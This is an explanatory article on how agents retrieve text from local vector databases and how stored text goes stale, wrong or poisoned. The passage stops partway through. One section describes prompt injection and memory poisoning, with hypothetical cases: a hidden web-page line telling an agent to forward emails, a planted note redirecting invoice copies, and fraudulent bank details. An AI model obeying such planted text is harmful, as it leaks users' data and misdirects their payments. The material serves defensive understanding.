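# Language-model agents with local vector databases: how retrieval works, how stored text goes stale or is poisoned, and how errors reach actions

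## What is an agent with a local vector database?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps and can call tools, for instance to read files, send mail or run code. Many agents keep the user's documents, and notes from their own earlier work, in a database on the user's machine. This is often a vector database, which finds text by similarity in meaning, whereas an ordinary search needs matching words. Coding assistants use one to find the relevant parts of a large program, and personal assistants use one to look up what a user told them weeks ago.

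### The agent loop and the context

A language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It produces sentences by adding each new token to the text and predicting again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. They are set by training on a very large body of text and stay fixed in ordinary use. All the information the model uses at a given step comes from either its weights or its context, which is all the text it reads at that step. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the program has fetched.

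An agent runs the model in a loop. The surrounding program sends the context to the model, which outputs either an answer for the user or a tool request that specifies details such as which file to open or what to search for. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *How Copilot understands your workspace*, part of the documentation for the assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes an example in which a user asks for error handling in a payment service. The agent searches for code related to payments, looks up how the project already handles errors, traces what calls the payment functions, finds the tests and settings, reads the files and then edits them. Later searches build on earlier results, so one misleading result near the start can misdirect the rest of the job.

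Agents retrieve text because a model's weights are poorly suited to storing facts that change, and normally contain nothing from a user's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique that most of these systems descend from. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and, in training, gave a text-generating model the five or ten passages closest to each question. Replacing the passages then updated what the system could answer, with no new training. On one standard set of questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the answer came from the database.

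The other reason is that a context has a maximum length. An agent can read all of a small project into its context, according to VS Code, but has to select parts of a larger one.

### How text enters the store

The write path adds text to the store by splitting it, embedding it and saving it, in that order. Google publishes a toolkit for building this on Android phones. The sample app in its *AI Edge RAG guide for Android* is small enough to follow from end to end, and starts from a single text file that the developer supplies.

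The program first splits the file into chunks, passages that it indexes separately. Google warns that a chunk that is too large will have an embedding too unspecific to be useful, while one that is too small will lack context. OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory as files on the user's computer, splits these files into chunks of about 400 tokens, each overlapping the next by 80, according to OpenClaw's *Builtin memory engine*. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut splits an idea between two chunks. Kilo Code's coding assistant instead divides code by its structure, making each function or class a block of 100 to 1,000 characters where it can, according to *Codebase Indexing*.

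A second neural network, the embedding model, then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The sample app uses a model called Gecko, which produces lists of 768 numbers. One version of Gecko embeds only the first 256 tokens of a chunk, so any text after that has no effect on whether a search finds the chunk.

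Finally the program saves the embeddings with their chunks, in this case in SQLite, a widely used database that keeps everything in an ordinary file. OpenClaw also uses SQLite, and reindexes its memory files about a second and a half after they change. If the user switches to another embedding model, OpenClaw rebuilds the whole index, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

### How a search works

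To read from the database, the program embeds the query with the same embedding model, compares the result with the stored embeddings and takes the *k* closest chunks (top-k retrieval). It then pastes their text, but not the embeddings, into the language model's context.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query embedding *q* and a stored embedding *d* it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

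The dot product *q* · *d* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, |*q*| and |*d*| are the arrows' lengths, each equal to the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. The cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose a small firm's agent has three sentences in its store, and someone asks it, "Which account do I pay the Northfield invoice into?" Two numbers per sentence embedding are enough to show the arithmetic, so let the question's embedding be (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

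| Stored sentence | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Northfield's invoices into the account ending 2210. | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Northfield delivers on the last Friday of the month. | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| The office plants need water on Mondays. | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With *k* = 2, the program returns the sentences about the account and the delivery day, and the model answers from the one about the account. The delivery sentence has the larger dot product only because its embedding is long, and dividing by the length corrects for that. Lewis and colleagues did not divide by length and ranked passages by the dot product itself.

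Top-k retrieval returns *k* items however poor the match. With *k* = 3, the search would also have returned the text about office plants. Some systems therefore set a minimum similarity. Kilo Code by default returns up to 50 results and discards any with a cosine similarity under 0.4. Google's sample app requests two chunks per question. Many systems also run a keyword search, as in OpenClaw's *Memory search*, where the program merges the two rankings by weight. Large stores also need special index structures to avoid comparing the query with every item.

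### Documents and the agent's own notes

A store can contain documents and long-term memory. Documents come from elsewhere and include manuals, source code, saved mail and reports. Long-term memory is the notes that the agent writes in one session and can read in later ones. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish long-term memory from short-term memory, which ends with the session. They sort the contents of long-term memory into facts (such as a user's preferences or a company's policies), records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can follow again. They regard procedures as the most consequential because these directly steer what the agent does.

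Formally, a memory system is a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a function that turns a context into a change to the store, and R is a function that turns a query into a set of stored entries. The context includes more than the user's words, so a web page or an email that the agent opened during the session can affect the note it writes at the end.

A user can ask an agent to save a note. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* gives the example "Remember that I prefer TypeScript", which the agent writes to a file. Agents also save notes without being asked. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw has the model replace it with a summary. Just before that, by default, it runs an extra turn, invisible to the user, that reminds the agent to save anything important. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves facts about the user's role, corrections, ongoing work and where to find things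 if the model judges that they will be useful later, and it displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it does so.

A person or a program can usually check an indexed document for errors by comparing it with the original. A note is the model's own summary of something it read or heard, and it may be the only record left. In OpenClaw, a single search can return both, because the user can add outside folders to the index that holds the agent's notes.

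The program can load stored text into the model's context automatically at the start of a session, or the agent can fetch it by calling a search tool. OpenClaw loads its main memory file, MEMORY.md, at the start and leaves most of the daily notes in the index until the agent calls the tool `memory_search`. Claude Code also has a MEMORY.md file and loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first. The agent opens more detailed files when it needs them, using ordinary file-reading tools rather than vector search.

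The model sees a line near the top of an automatically loaded file in every session, whatever the task. It sees a line in a searchable note only if the agent decides to search and the line ranks high enough to be returned. Google's sample app runs a search before every answer, so the model doesn't make that decision. The app is a retrieval pipeline and not yet an agent, because it calls no tools and can only reply, but its store works the same way as an agent's.

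### What "local" covers

In the phrase "local vector database", "local" describes only where the database is stored. The embedding model and the language model can each run on the user's device or on a company's servers, and different products use different combinations. The table lists arrangements described in the products' documentation as of late 2026.

| Product and setting | Store | Embedding model | Language model |
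|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sample app, default | On the phone (SQLite) | On the phone (Gecko) | On the phone (Gemma-3 1B) |
| The same app with the Gemini embedder | On the phone | Google's servers | On the phone |
| OpenClaw, default | User's computer (SQLite) | OpenAI's servers | User's choice, hosted or local |
| Kilo Code with LanceDB and Ollama | User's computer | User's computer | A separate setting |
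| Copilot in VS Code | Servers of GitHub or Azure DevOps | Remote, with the index | Usually remote |

Only the Google app keeps all three parts on the device by default, but its language model is small, with about a billion weights. The toolkit also accepts a language model on a server, according to Google's *AI Edge RAG guide*. By default, OpenClaw stores the files and the database locally but sends OpenAI every chunk it indexes and every query. To avoid this, a user can install a plugin that downloads a local embedding model of about 0.6 gigabytes.

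Kilo Code leaves indexing off until the user enables it. Its default store, LanceDB, keeps data in files and needs no server, and Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, can supply the embeddings. A hosted embedding service receives most of the indexed code in pieces, because the indexer works through each file block by block. The company's assurance that only small snippets leave the machine, never whole files, is therefore weaker than it sounds.

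Not every agent that can search a project uses embeddings, and older descriptions of these products can mislead. The code editor Cursor used to compute embeddings of its users' code and keep them on its own servers. When the user Alphayellowcat asked about the change in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor staff replied that the company was phasing this system out in favour of a fast text search, with an index inside the project's folder. They said current models do well enough with keywords. Another user objected that keyword search needs a word to start from, while embeddings had helped when one knew a concept but not its name in the code. Staff replied that the agent tries several likely words at once, which may well be right, but they gave no figures.

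### Stale, wrong and poisoned text

The formula for cosine similarity does not include who wrote a sentence, when they wrote it or whether it is true. If the account ending 2210 in the example above were the wrong one for Northfield's money, the sentence naming it would get the same score.

The sentence is stale if it was once correct but no longer is, for instance because Northfield changed banks in March and the note dates from January. It is wrong if it was never correct, perhaps because the agent misread 2201 on a scanned invoice. It is poisoned if somebody planted it to change what the agent later says or does. For example, a fraudster posing as Northfield might send a letter with "new" bank details, which the user files in a folder that the agent indexes. There are many other routes into a store. In each case, the sentence scores 0.96 and comes back at the top of the list.

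However, stale and poisoned text need different remedies. Claude Code can stamp a memory file with the time of its last change, which helps the model or a person judge whether a fact is out of date. A time stamp doesn't protect against the fraudster's letter, because the letter is newer than the genuine details and looks like an update to them.

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a web page telling the agent to forward the user's last ten emails. This can work because instructions and data arrive in the model's context in the same form. In a conventional database query, a programmer can mark input as data so that the database engine never executes it as a command. A language model has no equivalent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection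 is not SQL injection* that for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix.

Poisoning and prompt injection overlap. If a planted note contains an order, such as "always send a copy of invoices to this address", retrieving the note injects the order into the context. The fraudulent bank details contain no order, but they can still cause the money to go to the wrong account. Dash and colleagues add that the two differ in persistence. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, so the attacker has to get it there each time. With a poisoned memory, the attacker only has to store the text successfully once, and the agent's own searches can then bring it back.

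## How does a local store find text, and when does it miss?

A search can miss the right text even when everything in the store is correct and current. Each step between the original document and the model's context leaves something out, starting when the document is split.

### Chunks that lose their conditions

Suppose the firm's supplier agreement reads: "Pay Northfield's invoices into the account ending 2210. For orders above €10,000, use the escrow account instead." If the splitter cuts between these sentences, a question about paying Northfield retrieves the first, which looks like a complete answer. The second mentions neither Northfield nor invoices, so it may rank too low to be retrieved. If so, the agent pays the invoice for a €15,000 order into the account ending 2210 instead of the escrow account, because it has the correct general rule but not the exception.

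Larger chunks make such cuts rarer. However, they can also bring irrelevant text into the context and slow the system down, as *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) explains. One compromise is to search small pieces, which are easier to match, and return each match with enough surrounding text to double its length.

Overlap is the more common remedy. OpenClaw's 80-token overlap keeps any passage of up to 80 tokens whole in at least one chunk, but it doesn't help when a condition appears three paragraphs after the statement it qualifies. The overlap also produces about 25% more chunks, because each 400-token chunk starts only 320 tokens after the start of the previous one. The fixed-length baseline in *Breaking It Down* (2025) has the same proportions, with 1,000-token chunks and a 200-token overlap.

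Overlap may not help enough to justify the extra chunks it creates. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) varied the chunk size, overlap and splitting method on Natural Questions, a standard question set. Overlap brought no measurable benefit. Up to a context of about 5,000 tokens, splitting at sentence ends worked as well as splitting at changes of topic, which takes more computation. Bennani used Mistral-8B to answer and SPLADE to search, which matches weighted words rather than ordinary embeddings. Many of the questions also ask for a single fact, so the result may not carry over to contracts and policies, where an exception can matter as much as the rule.

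Another approach, which *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes as contextual retrieval, adds information about the whole document to each chunk before embedding it. In the example, adding a line such as "From the Northfield supplier agreement" would make the escrow sentence much easier to find.

### What a fixed-length embedding can't separate

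An embedding has the same length however many facts its chunk contains. Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that this length limits which documents a search can return together. If a store is large enough relative to its embedding length, some sets of documents can never be the top *k* results, however the user words the query.

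Their proof takes *n* documents, with embeddings of *d* numbers scaled to length 1. It requires that for every possible set of *k* documents, some query scores all of them above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. There are C(*n*, *k*) such sets, and the requirement implies

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*, and so *d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

This is because each set needs its own query embedding, and the gap forces any two of these embeddings to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points on a sphere in *d* dimensions can be that far apart.

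With γ = 0.1, a store of a million documents needs at least 52 numbers per embedding for *k* = 10 and at least 3,296 for *k* = 1,000. Google's Gecko produces 768. For 10,000 documents and *k* = 10, the minimum is only 33, so the theorem alone is no obstacle to a typical personal store. But this minimum is very generous. Weller and colleagues also had a computer freely adjust the embeddings to fit the required pairs of documents, without using any language. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 768 numbers would suffice for all pairs among about 1.7 million documents.

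Real embedding models do far worse. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test them, in which each document lists things one person likes and each query asks who likes a certain thing. Every query has two correct documents. The full version has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, but the correct answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A small version contains only those 46. The table gives recall, the percentage of correct documents that appear in the top 100 results for the full version and the top 2 for the small one.

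| Search method | Numbers per embedding | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever Llama3 8B | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several embeddings per document | 54.8 | 83.5 |
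| BM25 (keyword search) | none | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The models apparently get these scores because they don't learn to use the full capacity of their embeddings. The theorem doesn't explain the scores, since 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the small version in the experiment with freely adjusted embeddings, and most of these models have thousands. Unfamiliar subject matter isn't the cause either, since training a model on similar examples raised its recall in the top 10 of the full version to only 2.8%. For an agent's store, this suggests that a long note listing dozens of a user's preferences will be hard to find when searching for any one of them. Old and new versions of the same fact are also hard to tell apart, because they usually get similar embeddings.

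### Adding a keyword search

BM25, the best method in the table, scores a document by which of the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. It depends on exact wording, so when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embed's fell by 38.9%. Keyword search and embedding search fail on different queries, so hybrid search merges their results.

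The program can't simply add the scores, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 has no fixed maximum. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only an item's position in each list:

RRF(*x*) = Σ 1 / (*c* + *r*ᵢ(*x*))

Here *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the position of item *x* in list *i*, and *c* is a constant, usually 60. A list that doesn't contain the item adds nothing. Suppose someone at the firm asks, "What is the penalty if order NF-4471 arrives late?", and each search returns three chunks.

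| Chunk | Vector rank | Keyword rank | RRF score | Merged rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order NF-4471: 40 desks, may arrive late. | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 | 1 |
| The penalty for late payment is 2%. | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 | 2 |
| Northfield refunds 5% per week on overdue shipments. | 1 | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 3 |
| NF-4471 goes to gate B. | – | 3 | 1/63 = 0.0159 | 4 |

The vector search ranked the right answer first, but with *k* = 2 the merged search drops it because it shares no keyword with the question. With *c* = 60, any item in the top 61 of both lists beats an item that appears in only one, even in first place. Hybrid search therefore favours passages that both methods rank moderately well, and can lose a passage that only one method finds.

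A reranker can correct this. It is a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, so it doesn't depend on embeddings made in advance. The personal assistant tested in *On-device Semantic Selection Made Low Latency and Memory Efficient with Monolithic Forwarding* (2025) reranks the top ten results from each search, and this step took up most of its running time. Reading the text directly can be very accurate. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. But a reranker can't recover a passage that neither search returned.

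### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the query with every stored embedding. For 10,000 chunks and embeddings of 768 numbers, that means about 7.7 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in milliseconds, so a personal store of this size needs no special index.

With millions of chunks, programs usually switch to approximate search, which makes far fewer comparisons but misses some items. Engineers also measure these misses by recall, which here means the share of the true nearest items that the search found. At 90% recall, a search for the 100 nearest items misses ten of them on average. These misses are separate from the losses described above, because even the true nearest items may not contain the answer.

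One widely used design is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which connects the embeddings in a graph. A search goes as follows:

1. Every stored embedding is a node with links to some of its near neighbours. A random few nodes also appear in higher layers, where there are fewer nodes and the links reach further.
2. The search starts at an entry node in the top layer. It compares the query with that node's neighbours, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current node.
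3. It then drops down a layer and continues from the same node.
4. In the bottom layer, which contains every node, it keeps a list of the best nodes found so far. It follows the links of the closest node that it hasn't yet explored, and stops when the remaining candidates are all further away than the worst node on the list. The best *k* nodes on the list are the result.

The search can reach a node only through links, so it misses the right chunk if it never visits a node that links to that chunk. A longer list in step 4 makes a miss less likely but slows the search.

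Deleting items makes searches miss more. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three ways to delete items from an HNSW graph over repeated rounds of deletions and insertions: marking a node as deleted and leaving it out of the results, removing the node and its links, and rebuilding the graph from the remaining items. Marking was the fastest, but accuracy kept falling with each round. With removal, accuracy fell and then levelled off. Rebuilding kept accuracy highest but took the most computation. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a test that deleted 80% of the items, where recall fell fastest when the program removed nodes without repairing the links around them.

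A node that the program has only marked as deleted still affects later searches. According to *MERIT* (2026), such nodes can take up places on the candidate list. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that marking items as deleted barely reduced the number of comparisons per query in FAISS, a widely used search library, and that the marked items could change which live items it returned. The embedding also stays in the index, and an attacker who obtains it may be able to reconstruct its text.

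An item can also become impossible to find although nobody deleted it. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, traced this to how a common HNSW library reuses the place of a deleted node. Suppose the only link to note B comes from note A, and A is deleted. When a new item takes A's place, the library chooses new links for the surrounding nodes, and B may end up with none pointing to it. B's text is then still in the database, but no search can reach it, even with a longer candidate list.

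Xiao and colleagues deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a standard image dataset 3,000 times, equivalent to replacing the whole collection 150 times. By the end, 3% to 4% of the items were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. A personal store may never have that much turnover, but an unreachable note is missing from every search, whereas an ordinary approximate search misses different items for different queries. Xiao and colleagues propose a second index for the lost items, but the usual remedy, according to *SHINE* (2025), is to rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions.

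### Fitting the search onto a device

An embedding of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about 3 kilobytes, roughly twice the size of the 400 tokens of English text it might represent. A million such embeddings take up 3 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone to keep in memory for one app.

MicroNN, a search engine that Apple uses on its devices, keeps embeddings on disk (Pound, Goswami and colleagues, 2025). It sorts them into clusters of about 100 similar items and stores each cluster together in SQLite. A search compares the query with the centre of each cluster, then reads only the nearest clusters. On a public benchmark with about a million embeddings, a search for the 100 closest items found 90% of them in under 7 milliseconds, using about 10 megabytes of memory. The first search after an app starts is roughly ten times slower because nothing is in memory yet.

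Such a search misses items that lie just across a cluster boundary. MicroNN first puts new items in a separate group that every search reads in full, so searches don't miss them this way. Recall drops slightly when MicroNN later moves them into the clusters.

Filters can make a search miss more matches. Pound and colleagues give the example of a user with 100,000 photos, 15 of them from a trip to Seattle. If a program first finds the photos closest to "black cat playing with yarn" and then discards those not from Seattle, it may return nothing, even if one of the 15 is a perfect match. Applying the filter first and comparing the query with all 15 finds every match. MicroNN estimates how many items will pass the filter and uses that to choose the order. An agent that searches only notes from a certain week or project faces the same choice.

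Other systems save space by discarding embeddings and recomputing them when a search needs them. *LEANN* (2025) keeps the graph of links and recomputes the embeddings of the nodes a search visits. Its index is less than 5% of the size of the original data and needs a fiftieth of the storage that existing methods do. *EdgeRAG* (2024), tested on a small computer, the Jetson Orin, recomputes the embeddings of whole clusters and stores only those that would take too long to recompute. For collections too large for memory, it reports a 131% improvement in search latency, which presumably means a little over twice the speed, with slightly worse results.

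Whether recomputing is practical depends on the hardware. On the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes, according to *Signed but Steerable* (2026). At that rate of 1.8 seconds per passage, a search that recomputed 100 embeddings would take about three minutes. Suppliers therefore often ship document collections to such devices with the embeddings already made. Laptops with a neural-network chip can be much faster. In *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026), one such chip embedded text 9.1 times as fast as the laptop's ordinary processor. On 120 test questions, using the chip cut the time and energy for the whole process, from search to answer, to a quarter.

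Shorter embeddings and smaller models save resources too, but they find less of the relevant text. On the small version of LIMIT, an unusually hard test, cutting Gemini's embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 512 lowered recall in the top 10 from 72.4% to 58.4%, and cutting them to 128 lowered it to 37.0%. The loss from using a smaller model can be modest on more ordinary questions. In a search of a million passages from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, the small model MiniLM found 83.4% of the relevant passages in its top 10, and the larger bge-base found 88.1% (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When the Bill Falls*).

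The device also has to run the language model that reads the results. On the two phones tested in *SmartRAG* (2026), which stores its memory as a graph, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights was fast enough for practical use, but the version with 4 billion ran too slowly for a conversation.

### Changing the embedding model

Each embedding model arranges meanings in its own way, so a query from one model can't reliably search embeddings from another. For example, if a new model arranges meanings exactly as the old one did but rotated by 90 degrees, the embedding of the question about the account changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the old embeddings of the three stored sentences is then 0.28 for Northfield's account, −0.6 for its delivery day and 1 for the office plants. The program returns the sentence about the plants with a perfect score. It gives no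 error message, because the embeddings have the right number of values, and a minimum similarity doesn't filter out the result.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) measured how much recall drops when stores of a million texts keep their old embeddings after a change of embedding model. After a switch from MiniLM to MPNet, searches kept between 59% and 72% of the recall that full re-embedding would give. After a switch from GloVe, a much older method, they kept 21%. MiniLM and MPNet normally produce embeddings of different lengths (384 and 768 numbers), so these figures may depend on how Vejendla converted one to the other.

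Vejendla proposes an adapter, a small function that translates the new model's query vectors into the old model's arrangement. In the example above, it would turn them back by 90 degrees. Adapters trained on 20,000 texts embedded by both models recovered between 95% and 99% of the recall.

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results. When they switched from MiniLM to bge-base, the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64% of the new model's recall, while continuing to use MiniLM gave 94.7%. Across the model pairs they tested, an adapter beat the old model only when both models came from the Qwen3 family, and then by a negligible margin. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model ranked it among the closest to the query, while Zhao and colleagues used judgements of which passages were relevant. The second measure is closer to what an agent needs.

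The program therefore eventually has to re-embed everything. Until it finishes, it should keep searching the old index with queries embedded by the old model. If it overwrites the old embeddings one by one, the index will contain both kinds for a while, and neither model's queries can search all of it properly. The wait is bearable for a personal store, since 10,000 chunks would take about five hours even at the Raspberry Pi's speed.

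### When the passages don't contain the answer

After a miss, the model still receives *k* passages. It can respond that they don't contain the answer, answer from its weights, or get the answer wrong.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this choice in *Sufficient Context*, a study largely by Google researchers. They call the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, even an incorrect one, so a stale or planted passage can count as sufficient. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each question's context was sufficient, after it matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the context was insufficient 55.4% of the time.

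Giving the models passages to read reduced the share of questions they declined to answer, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop was appropriate, because many of the passages contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined, although Claude declined more than the others. The smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or declined even with sufficient context, which matters for agents that run entirely on a device. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

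Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict. The large models were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases, because they already knew the answer, filled a gap in the passages from their own knowledge or guessed a yes-or-no question correctly. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence estimate to decide when to answer, which raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

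The developer's instructions also strongly affect what a model does when a search misses. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, so it could answer most of them without a search. That was about six points better than its score with ordinary search results. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but replied that it had too little information when the search missed. Refusing under a strict instruction is usually safer for an agent that is about to act, but the user may conclude that the store doesn't contain the information.

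Irrelevant passages can make answers worse even when the right ones are present. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave a model every passage it needed to answer questions requiring several facts, then added one or two distracting ones. The first distracting passage lowered the quality of the answers significantly, and the second lowered it further. Bennani found that Mistral-8B's answers got worse once the context exceeded about 2,500 tokens. The effect depends on how the extra text relates to the question, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. In general, though, raising *k* to avoid misses risks making answers worse. Kilo Code's default of up to 50 blocks of code can come to more than 10,000 tokens, though a large current model probably handles a context of that length better than Mistral-8B would.

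Most of these tests allowed only one search per question. An agent that notices its first results are inadequate can search again with different words. Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency check to decide when to retrieve more, but they didn't test this use.

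## How does a store go stale, and can it correct itself?

Even a search that works perfectly returns outdated text if the store is out of date. A store goes out of date in four main ways, some of which are worse on a device that rarely connects to its sources.

| How the text became stale | Example | If the device rarely syncs |
|---|---|---|
| The source changed, but the program hasn't re-indexed it | Northfield has put new prices on its website, but the laptop still has last month's | Worse, because the old prices stay until the next sync |
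| Someone deleted the source, but its chunks remain | The firm withdrew a returns policy, but the agent still quotes it | Worse, because the device doesn't learn of the deletion |
| Old and new versions are both in the store | The 2025 and 2026 contracts are in the same folder | Much the same, because syncing adds the new contract without removing the old one |
| An agent's note outlived the situation it described | "Anna approves invoices", but Anna left in May | Somewhat worse, because the agent has fewer chances to read about the change |

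Even regular syncing, which delivers updated files, doesn't correct outdated notes. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a note that an engineer deployed software to an old server three months earlier. When the engineer deploys again, the agent still treats the note as relevant, although a newly updated instruction file requires a different system.

### How much of a store is stale?

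A simple model gives a rough idea of how much syncing matters. Suppose each item changes at its source at random, *r* times per day on average, independently of the other items. The chance that an item is still unchanged *t* days after the last refresh is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that it is stale is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If the program refreshes everything every *T* days, the average over that period is

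stale share = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−*rt*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With *r* = 0.05, or one change every 20 days on average, about 16% of the store is stale at a typical moment if the program refreshes it weekly, about 2.5% if it refreshes daily, and 48% if the device syncs once a month. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real store.

The model comes from research on keeping local copies of web pages up to date. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina defined measures of freshness and checked their analysis against data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), the most common assumption in scheduling such refreshes is still that pages change randomly and independently. This assumption fits files on a laptop less well,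 since one reorganisation can change fifty of them in an afternoon. The formula also assumes that each refresh is instant and complete, and it counts a corrected typo as a change.

The assumption that all items change equally often matters most. Suppose instead that a tenth of the items change every two days on average and the rest never do. The average rate is still 0.05, but a weekly refresh leaves only 7% of the store stale. But 72% of the items that do change are stale, and people probably ask about those items more often than about the ones that never change.

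### Why similarity can't pick the current version

Suppose a store contains "the service runs on port 8000" and a later entry, written after a migration, that says "the service runs on port 8080". The sentences differ by one number, so their embeddings are almost the same. A question about the port matches both about equally well, and their ranking doesn't depend on which one is current.

Retrieval sometimes favours the outdated version of a fact. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a runner whose best time over five kilometres was 27:12, and who months later mentions in passing having beaten it with 25:50. A question about the runner's best time matches the older message better because that message states the time as a plain fact.

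Even when a search returns both versions, the model may use the outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Given the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the old value. The updates were invented, for instance that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have preferred some old values because they looked familiar.

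It therefore seems better to retire the old version when the new one arrives. A program that uses similarity to do this would have to tell a contradiction from a restatement. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 labelled pairs of facts.

| Relation of the new fact to the stored one | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Adds detail | 22 | 0.938 |
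| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 |
| Says the same thing | 32 | 0.800 |
| Unrelated | 22 | 0.477 |

Contradictions were slightly more similar to the original than restatements were, because changing 8000 to 8080 is a smaller edit than rewording the sentence. Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, which is the chance that a randomly chosen restatement has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The comparison included all the other pairs, although the paper's introduction presents the result as the score for restatements against contradictions. The published distributions imply a score of about 0.5 for contradictions alone.

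### A rule for retiring old values

Yadav's system, MemStrata, instead uses a supersession rule:

1. A language model converts each new statement, where possible, into a subject, a relation and a single value, such as "the service's port", "is" and "8000".
2. The program looks for a current fact with the same subject and relation.
3. If that fact has a different value, the program marks it as ended and links it to the new one. If the value is the same, the statement is a duplicate. If there is no such fact, the program stores the statement as new.
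4. Searches return only current facts.

Yadav tested the rule on 90 pairs of statements about software. The statements in each pair differed only in one value, and no words such as "old" or "deprecated" showed which was current. The system received them in order and then answered a question about the current value. Everything ran on consumer hardware, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B writing the answers. The table shows how often the system answered with the outdated value.

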